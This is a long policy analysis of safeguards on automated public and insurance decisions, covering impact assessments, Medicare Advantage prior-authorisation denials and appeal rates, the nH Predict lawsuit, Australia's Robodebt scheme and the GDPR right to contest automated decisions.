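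The EU has postponed the Article 27 duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit scoring. The postponement is part of a package that the European Parliament endorsed on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted on 29 June. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes the package as the first substantive amendments to the Act since its adoption in 2024. Colorado has repealed its own assessment duty.

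According to EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position*, the same package lets organisations process sensitive data without consent to detect and correct bias, a change that the European Disability Forum opposes. The Forum has reason to worry about how else companies might use a list of disabled people. But an assessor who does not know which applicants are disabled cannot measure whether the software rejects them more often. Amsterdam discovered the bias in its first model only because it could compare results by nationality.

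### Green's institutional oversight

Green's proposal goes beyond both the Canadian and European rules. He wants governments to rely less on individual reviewers and more on what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a particular kind of decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It would then publish this justification for democratic review and could adopt the algorithm only with public approval.

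Nadia's city would first have to explain why a payroll score is a good basis for stopping someone's rent money. Then it would have to test its officers. Suppose it gives them 200 past claims under their normal workload, and the software's recommendation is wrong in 50. If the officers correct 10 of those mistakes but override 15 correct recommendations, the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 55. The city would then have to improve the officers' working conditions, find another safeguard or give up the software. By contrast, at least on the questionnaire that the employment-insurance programme used, a Canadian department gets two mitigation points for making overrides possible and one for logging them, whether or not its officers override the right cases.

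In Amsterdam, the city council voted on Smart Check only after the pilot had gone wrong. Green's proposal would have required public approval first. Public approval would not guarantee a fair result, because most voters never apply for welfare and might approve a system that subjects those who do to needless investigations. The people affected need a stronger voice than their share of the vote gives them, which is one reason to combine Green's proposal with the group rights that Kaminski and Malgieri support.

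The proposal would also cause delays, because officials would need months to run a proper test and hold a vote, and a backlog hurts people too. That is a good reason to exempt a tool that can only approve routine applications, but a much weaker reason to exempt software that stops benefits, because someone like Nadia can lose her home while the agency finds out whether its reviewers do their job well.

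### Whether assessments are only paperwork

Sceptics can point to the employment-insurance form, where an official answered questions about people's rights with a paragraph about workload. An organisation that wants to launch a system has an incentive to describe its effects as small, and it scores its own answers. A completed form may do harm if it reassures ministers and the public about a system that nobody has examined closely.

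The best argument for assessments is that the department had to publish that same form. Anyone can read that the model had a 90% success rate, that its worst mistake would be to deny someone a higher benefit, and that the programme was three points short of Level II. A union, journalist or opposition politician can use those facts to challenge the score. By contrast, Michigan's MIDAS accused people of fraud for years before an audit revealed how often it was wrong.

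An assessment can also protect people whom other forms of human involvement miss, including those who would never have appealed, because a department can fix a bad rule before it affects anyone. The questionnaire may also influence designers before they fill it in. A team that expects more scrutiny for automatic refusals has a reason to build a tool that can only approve people. There is no proof that the immigration department reasoned this way about study permits, but such an influence on design would be a considerable benefit even if no assessment ever stopped a project.

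Several changes would discourage careless assessments. The Secretariat could give unanswered risk questions the highest score instead of the lowest, make the 15% deduction depend on consulting the people affected, and publish the early version of each assessment alongside the final one. Departments could also report what happened after launch. The employment-insurance programme already planned to have staff check a random sample of closed claims. If it published the error rate from those checks, claimants could see whether the model was as accurate as the department had predicted, and the department could use the rate in its next assessment.

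## Medicare Advantage denials and the patients who appeal

An individual appeal, unlike an impact assessment, mostly helps the person who files it, so the value of appeals as a safeguard depends on how many people file them. The US government collects the figures needed to work out that number for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide health cover for older and disabled people.

Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. More than half of beneficiaries have joined a Medicare Advantage plan, whose insurer receives a fixed sum for each member. An insurer can therefore increase its profit by refusing to cover care. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), who audits the programme, raises this concern in *Some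 Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Insurers reply that their checks prevent waste. Snowbeck (2026) reports in *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* that the insurers' trade group, AHIP, cites an estimate that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary.

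### How an insurer refuses care

Insurers control spending through prior authorisation, which requires doctors to get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 99% of members need approval for some services, mostly expensive ones such as chemotherapy and stays in nursing facilities. The doctor or hospital sends a request with the patient's medical records. Staff at the insurer or a contractor compare it with Medicare's coverage rules and often with the insurer's own clinical criteria. Since January 2026 they have had seven days to answer an ordinary request, down from 14.

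Some insurers use prediction software at this stage, especially for post-acute care, the nursing or rehabilitation a patient needs after leaving hospital. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that denials of post-acute care had risen while insurers were investing in AI and other predictive tools to evaluate requests. The software did not necessarily cause the rise, since insurers may have bought it as part of a wider effort to cut costs.

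*Organization determinations*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a doctor or another suitably qualified health professional to review any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary before the insurer issues it, so software alone may not make these refusals. The reviewer must hold a current licence and know Medicare's coverage criteria. This per-decision review applies only to refusals, so an insurer may still approve requests automatically.

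Insurers told the Senate subcommittee that humans make all final denials, but the subcommittee documented ways insurers may have pressured employees to follow the software's recommendations.

### Five levels of appeal

A patient can appeal a denial, and a friend, relative, doctor or lawyer can help. The table combines the *Managed Care Appeals Flow Chart* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, with *Medicare Advantage Appeals*, a patient guide from Medicare Interactive. Its time limits are for ordinary requests for care. For urgent requests, the limit is 72 hours at each of the first two levels of appeal.

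| Level | Who decides | Time limit | How the case gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The insurer | 30 days | The patient or doctor appeals |
| 2 | An independent review entity | 30 days | Automatically, if the insurer upholds any part of its denial |
| 3 | An administrative law judge | None | The patient appeals, if at least $200 is at stake |
| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council | None | The patient appeals |
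| 5 | A federal district court | None | The patient sues, if at least $1,960 is at stake |

The second level of appeal is the most unusual because it is automatic. If the insurer upholds its denial or misses the deadline, it must send the file to an outside company under contract to Medicare. A patient who is too ill or discouraged to continue still gets an independent decision, as long as someone filed the first appeal.

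The automatic step may also make insurers look more carefully at first appeals. Private insurers in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and in the federal marketplace for individual insurance have no such step. In 2025, insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplace, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The inspector general has suggested that automatic review may help explain the difference, but the three programmes cover different people and treatments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

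### What appeals undo

In 2024, insurers decided 52.8 million requests for Medicare Advantage members and fully or partly denied 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, which is the filing rate. Insurers then fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered, which is the reversal rate. Multiplying the two gives the share of all denials that appeals undid:

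0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093, or 9.3%

Out of every 1,000 denials, people appealed 115, of which insurers overturned 93 and upheld 22. Nobody appealed the other 885. Nationally, appeals changed about 380,000 denials, and about 3.6 million went unchallenged.

These totals cover every denial, whether or not software played a part. They measure how well appeals work as a safeguard, but not whether AI makes more mistakes than people do. A bill before Congress would require insurers to report how many requests they approve or deny with the help of technology such as AI.

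The same calculation isn't possible with KFF's figures for 2025 because the largest insurers did not have to publish how many people appealed. These insurers denied 12% of ordinary requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. KFF had actual counts for 2024, but for 2025 it had to combine percentages from the insurers' websites, weighted by membership, so the drop from 81% to 67% may come from the change in method. If people still appealed 11.5% of denials, appeals would have reversed just under 8% of all denials in 2025.

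An insurer's denial rate can mislead too. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests in 2024, the highest share among large insurers, and Elevance denied 4.2%, the lowest. But UnitedHealth handled 1.0 requests per member and Elevance 3.0, because insurers differ in which treatments need approval. Both companies therefore issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

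Insurers reverse four out of five denials that people challenge, but this does not show what share of all denials are wrong, because 885 in every 1,000 go unchallenged. Suppose that every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial that survived an appeal was right. The overall error rate would then be 9.3% if all the unchallenged denials were right and 97.8% if they were all wrong. The appeal figures are consistent with any rate in that range.

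Denials that go unchallenged probably differ from those that are appealed. A doctor has more reason to spend time on an appeal when the patient's records clearly support the request. The doctor may also send a test result that was missing from the original request, in which case the insurer could have been right to refuse on the evidence it had.

Insurers may also reverse denials to protect their quality ratings. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) notes that an insurer's rating suffers if the independent reviewer disagrees with the insurer. An insurer that expects few appeals might prefer to reverse the appealed denials rather than defend them.

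Estimating the error rate requires examining a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general did this for denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The sample yielded 247 cases suitable for review. Specialists in Medicare's rules checked each case, and doctors examined the medical records when the dispute concerned medical need. Care counted as necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed that it was.

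The auditors estimated that 13.3% of denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. If that rate still held in 2024, insurers would have wrongly denied about 545,000 requests that year. Applying the 80.7% reversal rate to all denials would give 3.3 million, six times as many.

The audit also estimated that the 15 insurers denied 1,631 requests that met the rules in that one week, and reversed about 343 of those denials (21%) within three months. Most of the reversals followed an appeal. Every sampled patient who appealed a wrong denial won, but most patients did not appeal.

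Insurers probably overturned some denials on appeal that the auditors would not have called wrong. According to the inspector general, insurers overturned nearly 6% of prior authorisation denials on appeal in 2018. In the 2019 sample, 2.8% of denials were of requests that met Medicare's rules and were later reversed. The confidence interval for the 2.8% estimate reaches 5.7%, so the two figures may not really differ.

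The audit covers only one week, more than seven years ago, and does not identify denials that software influenced. The auditors also could not always tell whether Medicare would have considered a denial improper, because its guidance at the time was vague about when insurers could add their own criteria.

### A cane and a walker

Those extra criteria caused many of the wrong denials. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. The insurer's criteria treated the two as similar and allowed only one such device every five years. Medicare had no such limit, and the doctors on the audit panel found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. Another patient, who still had pain and weakness in one hand five months after a fall, could not have an MRI without first having an X-ray, although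 an X-ray can miss the kind of injury the doctors suspected.

The five-year limit is a systemic error, so a successful appeal gets one patient a walker but leaves the limit in place. Australia's Robodebt scheme showed this weakness of individual appeals on a much larger scale.

The audit led the inspector general to recommend clearer guidance on insurers' criteria, and the government agreed. Under a rule that took effect in June 2023, prior authorisation may not make coverage more restrictive than it is in traditional Medicare.

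One of the audit's payment cases shows how a sample can expose a software fault. An insurer's system had picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapist, which made the therapist appear to be out of network. The insurer discovered the fault only after the auditors asked for the file. It then reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

### Who appeals

People appeal more often when the refused care is expensive. The inspector general's office published two studies of post-acute care in June 2026, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. They cover requests that 19 insurers decided in June 2024. The table compares their results with KFF's figures for all services in 2024. Its last column shows the filing rate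 multiplied by the reversal rate.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Filing rate | Reversal rate | Denials undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The patients in the last three rows are often in the hospital when the denial arrives. The hospital has staff who know how to appeal, and it needs the bed, which may explain why so many more of these denials are appealed. The reversal rate falls as the filing rate rises, perhaps because people with weaker cases start to appeal. But the types of care also differ in other ways, so this can't be confirmed from the table alone.

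The reversal rate is a poor guide to where refusals most often stand. In the table, about 47 of every 100 requests for a rehabilitation facility end in a refusal that stands, compared with about 10 of every 100 for a skilled nursing facility, where the reversal rate is 95%. Some of these refusals will be correct, and only another audit could show how many. The 95% rate is still alarming, and the inspector general is right to worry about similar patients who did not appeal.

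Appeal figures leave out mistaken approvals, because nobody appeals when an insurer pays for six weeks of rehabilitation and two would have been enough.

After a denial, a patient can go without the care, pay for it or appeal, according to the inspector general. For cheap items, paying is often easier. The walker would have cost about $112, too little to take to a judge at the third level of appeal. Many other patients find the process intimidating or do not know that they can appeal, according to earlier KFF research summarised in *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, by the medical billing company Sunknowledge.

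A successful appeal also takes time that some patients don't have. Initial denials delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, and many members pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital. One patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a scan to determine how far the disease had spread. The audit's doctors concluded that the original request had contained enough evidence.

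The share of denials appealed in 2024 ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may be more likely to settle a disagreement informally or less willing to dispute a denial.

It is harder to find out which patients are least likely to appeal, because insurers report only totals for each contract. The Biden administration had required insurers to study how prior authorisation affects members with certain social disadvantages, which would have served as a limited impact assessment. In June 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the requirement. People who already live in nursing homes clearly face more refusals. Insurers denied 40% of their requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else.

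### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute about software in Medicare Advantage concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, which manages post-acute care for several insurers. In November 2023, the families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company wrongly cut off post-acute care by using nH Predict instead of the claims review that members had paid for through their premiums.

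The suit followed an investigation by the health news outlet STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm had predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, the margin would be about five hours. Staff held to such a target would have almost no authority to reach a different result, whatever their qualifications. The court has not decided whether the allegation is true.

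UnitedHealth says medical directors, not AI, make coverage decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, describes the tool as a guide that helps families and care providers understand what support a patient may need. The spokesperson says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

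In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. Both claims depend on whether UnitedHealth reviewed care the way it had promised its members. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over internal records, including any that show whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

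The case is still far from a verdict. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, the plaintiffs opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence. The two sides had not yet argued whether the plaintiffs may represent other members in a class action.

The inspector general reported that naviHealth handled half of all requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers decided for themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers later reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. These figures suggest that something is wrong with the first review, but they do not show which denials involved nH Predict, and naviHealth may have received different kinds of requests.

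### AI in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has rarely used prior authorisation, but on 1 January 2026 the government began testing it in a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Technology companies use AI and other tools to process requests in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. The pilot covers services that the government considers vulnerable to fraud, waste or abuse, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implants that stimulate nerves. AAMC's *CMMI Releases New Prior Authorization Model for Medicare* notes that doctors and other providers can choose whether to submit a request in advance.

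Appeals have been a weaker safeguard in traditional Medicare than in Medicare Advantage. In 2022, the last year with comparable figures, people in traditional Medicare appealed 6.4% of prior authorisation denials and won 28.7% of those appeals, so appeals overturned 1.8% of denials. The original decisions may have been better, or the appeal reviewers may have been stricter. If the same pattern continues, few patients in the pilot are likely to get a refusal overturned.

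The first reported results come from Senator Cantwell's office, whose *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* uses Washington State Hospital Association data to report longer waits at 16 hospitals in the state. The senator opposes the pilot and hospitals have an interest in fewer checks, so the report needs independent confirmation. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* predicts a modest effect in the first year, because relatively few patients use these services and prior authorisation cannot directly reduce the rising price of skin substitutes, which account for most of the spending.

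The government could find out whether the pilot's refusals are correct by having doctors re-examine a random sample of them, as the inspector general did for Medicare Advantage. Longer waits do not show whether the refusals are correct, and neither would a count of successful appeals.

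## Australia's Robodebt scheme and appeals that did not change the system

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a largely automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. The scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly found its method unlawful. The department responsible corrected the debts in those cases but kept using the method on everyone else.

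Carney, a law professor, made one of these rulings while on the tribunal. The fullest account of the scheme comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes that heard 115 witnesses. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the overview of its findings.

### How averaging produced a debt

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. But the tax office had only a total from each employer for a period of employment, and employers could report that period as the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services compared these totals with the earnings people had declared. If the two differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply or did not resolve the difference,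 the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then counted an overpayment in every fortnight where this average was too high for the benefit the person had received.

Suppose Tom, a warehouse worker, earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then loses his job. From January to June he earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$150. His employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights.

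| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit Tom received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$175 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$425 |

The supposed overpayment comes to A$5,525 over 13 fortnights. The scheme added a 10% penalty, which brings Tom's debt to A$6,077.50, although he declared his income correctly and owes nothing. If his employer had reported the exact dates he worked, the software would have put all his wages in the right half of the year and found no debt.

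Replying could also produce a debt. Tom might log in, see that his employer had reported A$26,000, and confirm the figure because it was correct. The department did not warn people that it would treat this confirmation as agreement and average the figure. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

### Who had to prove the debt

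The department had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt and treated a difference as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, made the employer provide details of each payment. Under Robodebt the department sent out 20,000 notices a week and left this work to the recipients. The planned savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters.

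Whoever claims a debt normally has to prove it, but Robodebt reversed this burden. Recipients had to disprove debts up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some people were embarrassed to tell a former employer they had been on benefits. Others never saw the letter because it went to an old address or an online account they no longer checked. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have foreseen that it would average the income of most of the others.

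Putting a person back into the process would not have been enough. In 2015 staff ran a manual version of the scheme, and they also relied on the tax figure when nobody replied. The department later hired many temporary workers because the online service had failed, but the averaging continued. An officer could have prevented Tom's debt only by asking when he had worked, as officers had done before the scheme.

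### What a successful appeal changed

After two internal reviews, Tom could have appealed free of charge to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department and could reconsider his debt. According to Carney, the department sometimes avoided issuing the formal decision people needed to go to the tribunal. Only about one debt in 2,000 reached it. The filing rate in Medicare Advantage was far higher, but it counts first appeals to the insurer, and no such figure exists for Robodebt's internal reviews because the department did not label the cases. Staff had to search files by hand for suspiciously steady fortnightly earnings to find even the tribunal cases.

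Most tribunal members who considered averaging doubted it. Kyrou, the judge who became president of the tribunal's successor, reports in the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024) that 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 questioned averaging as proof of a debt and about 114 accepted it. Carney counts around 210 that found the scheme unlawful. Kyrou's 431 probably include decisions in which a member found the evidence too weak without ruling on the method as a whole.

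In March 2017 Carney was one of the tribunal members who ruled against the scheme. Before deciding, he put legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not answer two of his questions or address whether averaging was lawful. He ruled that an average could not prove an overpayment. The department decided it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, and did not mention it to the tribunal in later cases.

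A ruling like this would have cancelled Tom's debt but not the debt of a colleague who had lost the same job on the same day.

### Why the rulings set no precedent

A tribunal member decides the right outcome in one case. The tribunal heard these cases in private, with only the applicant present, and did not publish its decisions, so Tom would not have known that a member had already rejected the argument against him. A published decision would not have bound other members as a court's decision can, but they could have read it and applicants could have quoted it.

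A party who lost at the tribunal's first level could appeal to the second, which usually published its decisions. When the first level rejected averaging, the person had won and had no reason to appeal. The department did have a reason, but it never appealed against such a ruling. In May 2018 one of its lawyers advised against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The people in the 114 cases where a tribunal member accepted averaging could have appealed, but they would have had to argue against the department at an adversarial hearing.

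The department justified continuing by pointing out that tribunal members disagreed with each other. This was not a reasonable excuse, because the department was avoiding a final answer rather than seeking one. Its lawyers had also concluded that the rulings they reviewed contained no error of law. If the lawyers were right, the department had no legal basis for continuing to raise debts by the method those rulings had rejected.

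### Who could have acted on the pattern

The head of the Department of Social Services, which made welfare policy, had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, but Kyrou reports that nobody passed the adverse rulings on to the head. Elizabeth Bundy, the official in charge of internal reviews at the Department of Human Services, told the inquiry that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

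Other officials knew enough to act. In late 2014 the policy department's own lawyers warned that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. In mid-2018 a tribunal ruling did reach the policy department, which asked an outside law firm for advice. In August the firm advised in a draft that the law did not allow averaging. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

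The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also had a chance to stop the scheme. He obtained the 2014 warning, but in April 2017 he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The Administrative Review Council could have monitored the tribunal's decisions and reported the pattern to the Attorney-General, but the government had stopped funding it in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt.

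An appeal can correct a system only if its result reaches someone able to change the rule. Most of the Robodebt rulings reached only officials who dealt with individual cases. But the policy department received both the 2014 warning and the 2018 advice and did not change the rule. Better reporting would have made the rulings harder to ignore, but someone would still have had to be willing or obliged to act on them.

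### A test case and a class action

Two people took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish a debt because the applicant's income had varied. The department could have asked the court to rule on the method, but it recalculated her debt to zero from other evidence, hoping to end the case without a judgment that would affect all the debts based on averaging.

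The second case, Amato, ended the practice of raising debts from averaged income alone. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaged pay data could prove a debt only with further evidence that the person's income had been steady over the exact dates the employer reported. On 19 November a minister announced that the government would stop raising debts from averages alone. The government settled the case, and later that month the court declared that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The declaration was public and came from a court, so the department could not dismiss it as one tribunal member's opinion.

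On the day of the minister's announcement, recipients began a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of many people. The lawsuit therefore came too late to end averaging, but it helped people who had never appealed. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself. The government then announced it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start.

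The later settlement followed an appeal by the recipients' lawyers, Gordon Legal, who argued that the original compensation was inadequate. They filed the appeal in September 2024, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* reports that up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs bring the total to A$548.5 million. The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026.

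| What the government refunded, cancelled or agreed to pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts refunded or cancelled | A$1.751 billion |
| Compensation distributed in 2022 | A$112 million |
| Settlement agreed in 2025, including costs | A$548.5 million |
| Total | About A$2.41 billion |

The first row appears to include the A$746 million that the government refunded to about 381,000 people, since the total otherwise does not match the A$2.4 billion in Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025). If so, the government cancelled about A$1 billion in debts that people had not yet paid.

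About 450,000 people joined the class action, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*. An even split would give each of them about A$250 from the 2022 compensation and about A$1,060 from the new compensation. Actual shares will differ, partly because only people who registered by 15 May 2026 can receive the new money. Compensation also cannot undo the worst of the harm, as Reuters reports that the inquiry found the scheme had caused multiple suicides.

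### A tribunal that can report systemic errors

In October 2024 the government replaced the old tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal. Kyrou describes five changes meant to prevent another Robodebt:

- The president must inform ministers and agencies of systemic problems that appear in the tribunal's cases.
- A senior panel can decide important cases, and other members who are not judges must take its rulings into account.
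- The Administrative Review Council is back, with the power to investigate systemic problems.
- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- The tribunal must publish decisions that involve a significant point of law or have significant implications for policy.

Kyrou believes these powers would have brought Robodebt to public attention by about March 2017. He acknowledges that a department could still settle a case before the senior panel ruled on it, as the government tried to do in Masterton. But the president could now report the problem to ministers and the council at the same time.

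The first test concerned a problem much like Nadia's late wages. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, had put earnings in the wrong fortnights when a person's pay period overlapped two benefit periods, causing at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. The old tribunal ruled on the problem in 2024, officials suspended debt recovery, and in December Kyrou made the problem the new tribunal's first systemic referral. The council declined to investigate. Parliament eventually dealt with the errors through a retrospective law and a compensation scheme. The response was much faster than in Robodebt, but the tribunal had not discovered the problem, which the Ombudsman had reported on in August 2023.

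Carney thinks the reforms protect individuals better but will do much less about systemic errors, because so few cases reach the tribunal. The tribunal had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 decisions in such cases by the end of July. Second-level hearings in these cases used to be public but are now private, so the public depends more on the tribunal to choose the right decisions to publish.

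The tribunal also missed another unlawful system. In April 2022 the law changed to let officials choose whether to cancel a jobseeker's payment for breaking certain rules, but the software kept cancelling payments as if cancellation were mandatory. The employment department took ten months to pause the cancellations after it recognised the problem. In December 2025 it promised that public servants would again be involved in decisions to penalise jobseekers. It planned to resume some of the suspended penalties on 26 October 2026. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decision-making.

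### The law that Australia has not yet passed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automation in its services. Under that framework, agencies would give people a clear way to seek review, explain in plain language how each system works, and let independent experts examine its rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations at least in principle, but accepting these two committed it to very little because it had only to "consider" reform.

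Officials consulted 46 stakeholders between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework for federal agencies, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. The government still had no draft law at that point, three years after the inquiry's report.

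Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgments and make them assess risks and explain automated decisions, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It would also require human oversight and give people review rights, according to Wright's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The bill would prohibit unlawful automation, but Robodebt was already unlawful, so that clause would help only if somebody enforced it. The duty to explain might have helped more, because Robodebt's debt notices did not tell people how the department had calculated their debts.

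Existing guidance would not have caught Robodebt either. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal laws, tells departments that a system needs express legislative authority before it can make decisions under an act. Departments use this guidance when they ask for new legislation, but the officials behind Robodebt had told cabinet that they did not need any.

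From 10 December 2026, a more general duty will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies if they use software to make, or substantially help make, decisions that significantly affect people. In July the privacy regulator was still preparing guidance on it, according to the Law Council of Australia's *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026). The organisations will not have to disclose how the software works. In Robodebt, even the experienced lawyers who brought the Federal Court cases could not find out exactly how the department calculated the debts.

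## The right to contest an automated decision in Europe and Britain

Robodebt's recipients could appeal, but without knowing how the department had calculated their debts. European law is meant to give people both a way to challenge an automated decision and enough information to do so. Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, organisations that rely on a contract or on consent to make a solely automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

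### Three rights in one sentence

Suppose Nadia, the cleaner whose wages were paid late, applies to an online lender for a loan. The lender's software reads her payroll record, finds no pay in March and double pay in April, and rejects her application because her income looks irregular.

The right to human intervention lets her require the lender to have an employee review the refusal. Unlike review of each decision, it helps only people who ask for it after the software has turned them down. If the employee has only the payroll record, the gap in March will count against her application as much as it did in the automated decision.

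The right to express a point of view lets Nadia send her payslips and her employer's note, but that right alone would allow the lender to file them and do nothing. The right to contest also requires the lender to consider whether the refusal was wrong. Under the European regulators' 2017 guidelines, the reviewer should also consider anything the person has added, which connects the three rights.

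Nadia might not be able to use these rights against her city. A public authority that stops benefits automatically would normally rely on a law authorising this, and Article 22(3) does not apply to decisions authorised in this way. The law must contain its own suitable safeguards, so her protection would depend on where she lives. France, for example, forbids its public authorities from deciding administrative appeals by software alone.

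### What the text leaves open

The organisation that made the decision also supplies the reviewer, who may be a colleague of the person who set the threshold. Article 22(3) does not require an independent second opinion like the one Medicare Advantage patients get automatically if their insurer upholds a denial.

Article 22(3) also sets no standard for the review. One reviewer might ask whether the software followed the lender's rules. It did, because the payroll record shows no pay in March, so Nadia would lose. Another might ask whether she is likely to repay, read the employer's note and approve the loan. Both could say they had considered her challenge. The choice of standard matters most for systemic errors, because a reviewer who only checks that the software applied its rule will never find fault with the rule.

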